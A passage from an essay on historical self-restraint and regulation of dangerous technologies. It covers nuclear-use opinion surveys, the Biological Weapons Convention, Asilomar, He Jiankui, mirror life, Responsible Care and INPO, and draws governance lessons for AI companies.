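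Respondents who chose to kill civilians had motives besides saving soldiers. In another version of the scenario, the United States could end the war by letting Iran's supreme leader keep a purely spiritual role. Preble reports in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (2017) that 41.1% took that deal and 40.3% still chose to kill 100,000 civilians. In Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017), Sagan calls public support for sparing civilians "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

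Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, repeated the Iran story in 2024 with 2,957 Americans and varied the number of soldiers at risk. When the story gave no figure for American deaths, 13.8% preferred the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. With 40,000 soldiers at risk, 50% did. For the strike that would kill 2 million, support rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. More than a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when it would save just 100 soldiers. Among people who had first seen only the strike that would kill 2 million, overall support for a nuclear attack rose when Slovic and colleagues added the one that would kill 100,000. An option that seems unacceptable on its own can seem moderate next to a worse one, and AI developers who compare themselves with a more reckless rival may make the same mistake.

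However, international law seems to strengthen restraint about using nuclear weapons by reminding people why the law exists. A post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money points out that support for using nuclear weapons falls in experiments that tell people about international law or the weapons' effects on people, and that many Americans with military training regard such use as a war crime. Other experiments found a similar effect with fines and taxes that came with a reason.

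Survey respondents also know that their answers won't kill anyone. Sagan and Valentino think their survey probably understated support for using nuclear weapons, because it couldn't recreate the anger and urgency of a real war. But responsibility for real deaths might equally make people more cautious. Judging by the surveys, voters probably wouldn't stop a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons, but Tannenwald's argument is mostly about leaders, whom nobody has been able to test. If the taboo exists mainly among a few hundred leaders, officials and officers, it could weaken quickly when people who don't share it replace them.

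### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons. The Soviet Union was one of its three official custodians, but Soviet leaders then greatly expanded their own biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s they hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines and vaccines. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

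The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The truth came out mainly because people disclosed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described his work. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

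The Soviet government had no wish to keep the treaty banning biological weapons. The treaty may even have made matters worse by giving the Soviet Union a large advantage over countries that obeyed it. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it to, but with no inspections to confirm this, some Soviet officials assumed it was a trick.

Inspection is harder for germs than for uranium. A few cells can grow into a large stock within days, and a vaccine factory can use much of the same equipment as a weapons plant. This is one reason negotiations over an inspection system dragged on until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

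The later treaty on chemical weapons does have inspectors, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that its members had declared. But members may not declare everything they have. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over its declared chemicals, but its forces used the nerve agent sarin in 2017.

### Scientists who agreed to wait

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some worried that an altered bacterium, such as one carrying genes from a cancer virus, might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied, although no law required them to.

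About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most research on recombinant DNA under precautions matched to each experiment's danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They advised against a few experiments altogether. The next year the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of American biology, turned the advice into rules for anyone who took its money. It relaxed the rules as the feared accidents failed to happen.

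People who want AI researchers to regulate themselves most often cite Asilomar, which shows that scientists can stop when they are worried. But conditions were unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most of their leaders knew each other, the pause lasted months and hardly anyone was making money from the technique yet. Scientists also had to rely on restraint alone only until the rules arrived. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet government, whose scientists attended, was preparing to use the same methods in secret.

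By 2018 the tools were far cheaper and many more people could use them. That November He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. An international summit had declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to do this before scientists had settled whether it was safe and society had broadly agreed to it. Most of He's colleagues around the world agreed, but that made no difference because the procedure needed only one willing scientist and a small team.

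Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade He Jiankui's implantation of gene-edited embryos, but they set no criminal penalty, and Chinese investigators said that he had forged his ethics approval. Several foreign scientists knew about his plans beforehand. At least one urged him not to go ahead, but none raised a public alarm. They had restraint of their own but no obvious authority to report him to. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo, but this limit came only after the case had shown the need for it, too late to protect the children.

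The latest attempt at restraint came earlier in the technology's development. All known organisms build their proteins and DNA from molecules with a particular handedness, like a left or right glove. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*) that immune systems might fail to recognise such a cell, and that the viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to build one unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of them had been trying to make mirror cells and had stopped.

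The call not to create mirror bacteria has won wide support among biologists, and in 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium, but neither is binding. The 2024 group thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, and nobody has announced one since. Because nobody appears able to build one yet, researchers give up little by holding back, and the agreement won't be tested until someone can. Researchers already disagree about where to stop, because single mirror molecules could make long-lasting medicines, but the machinery for producing them in quantity would also bring a mirror cell closer.

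### Chemical companies and nuclear operators

In December 1984, gas from an American-owned pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. Because many chemical companies never joined, researchers could compare members with non-members, which is impossible for most promises of this kind.

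In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared chemical companies that had joined the industry's Responsible Care programme with those that had not. They used government data on toxic releases between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for how poisonous each chemical was and for the size and type of each plant. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The companies that joined also tended to pollute more than others in their line of business, so a customer who took membership as a sign of good behaviour would have been misled. At the time, the trade association running the programme did not send outsiders to check members or expel those who ignored its codes. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

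Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison can't prove that membership itself slowed them down. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to correct for that choice. They found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants elsewhere, but also that the programme cut industrial accidents by more than half. Both results make sense if the codes worked where they served the companies' interests. An explosion wrecks the owner's plant and injures its staff, while steady pollution mostly harms other people. AI companies may likewise be better at preventing theft of their own models than harm to strangers.

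After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran an American nuclear plant joined. The title of Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the companies' shared predicament, in which one more serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against them all. INPO sends experienced teams to inspect each plant, then grades it. At a yearly meeting, chief executives learn in front of their peers how their plants compare. Insurers also consider the grades when they set premiums.

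Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to roughly one by the early 1990s. The decline can't all be credited to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules over the same period, and there was no group of non-members to compare with.

Rees's evidence suggests that peer pressure and regulation complemented each other in the US nuclear industry. For years the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, told Philadelphia Electric that it was running its Peach Bottom plant badly, and the company's leaders did little about it. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the two top executives left the following year. Shame alone had not been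 enough to make the executives act. But the commission might not have known what to fix without people who understood how a plant should run, and the threat of closure made other companies more willing to listen to INPO.

### What a few surviving cases can tell us

These cases are few, and they differ from one another in many ways. INPO had a regulator behind it and Responsible Care largely did not, but nuclear operators were also much more afraid of sharing the blame for a disaster, and we can't separate the effects of these two differences. People also remember cases because they ended dramatically, while a laboratory that quietly dropped a dangerous idea, or a treaty that a government was never tempted to break, leaves historians much less to study.

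A long run of good luck can also look like a reliable system. If the chance of a nuclear attack were a constant 1% a year, the world would have had a 44% chance of getting through the 81 years since Nagasaki without one (0.99⁸¹). At 3% a year, it would still have had about an 8% chance. The record therefore rules out a very high annual risk, but not one that would be intolerable over a few centuries.

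Near misses also appear in the record as successes. In 1961 an American bomber carrying two large nuclear weapons crashed in North Carolina, and the impact set off all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of them. A disaster that left no one to record it would be missing altogether, so anyone who studies the record will find that the limits have always prevented one. The danger hasn't passed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) counts three theatres in which states carried out military operations in 2025 under the shadow of nuclear weapons.

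AI also differs from each of these technologies in ways that mostly make it harder to control. People can copy a trained model but not a bomb's uranium. Other countries can detect bomb tests from shaking in the ground and traces in the air, while a company can train and use a model without anyone outside noticing. In that respect AI is closer to biological weapons, where a treaty without inspectors failed.

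Berg's colleagues gave up a few months of research that had no customers yet, while AI developers would be giving up products that already bring in billions of dollars. The nuclear operators that formed INPO were mostly regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching each other how to run a reactor safely. AI companies compete for the same customers and may not want to share what they know. Like the operators, they are few, and a catastrophe at one could turn the public against the rest. But a nuclear operator knew that the commission could close its plant the next morning, and no American regulator yet has that power over an AI company's training run.
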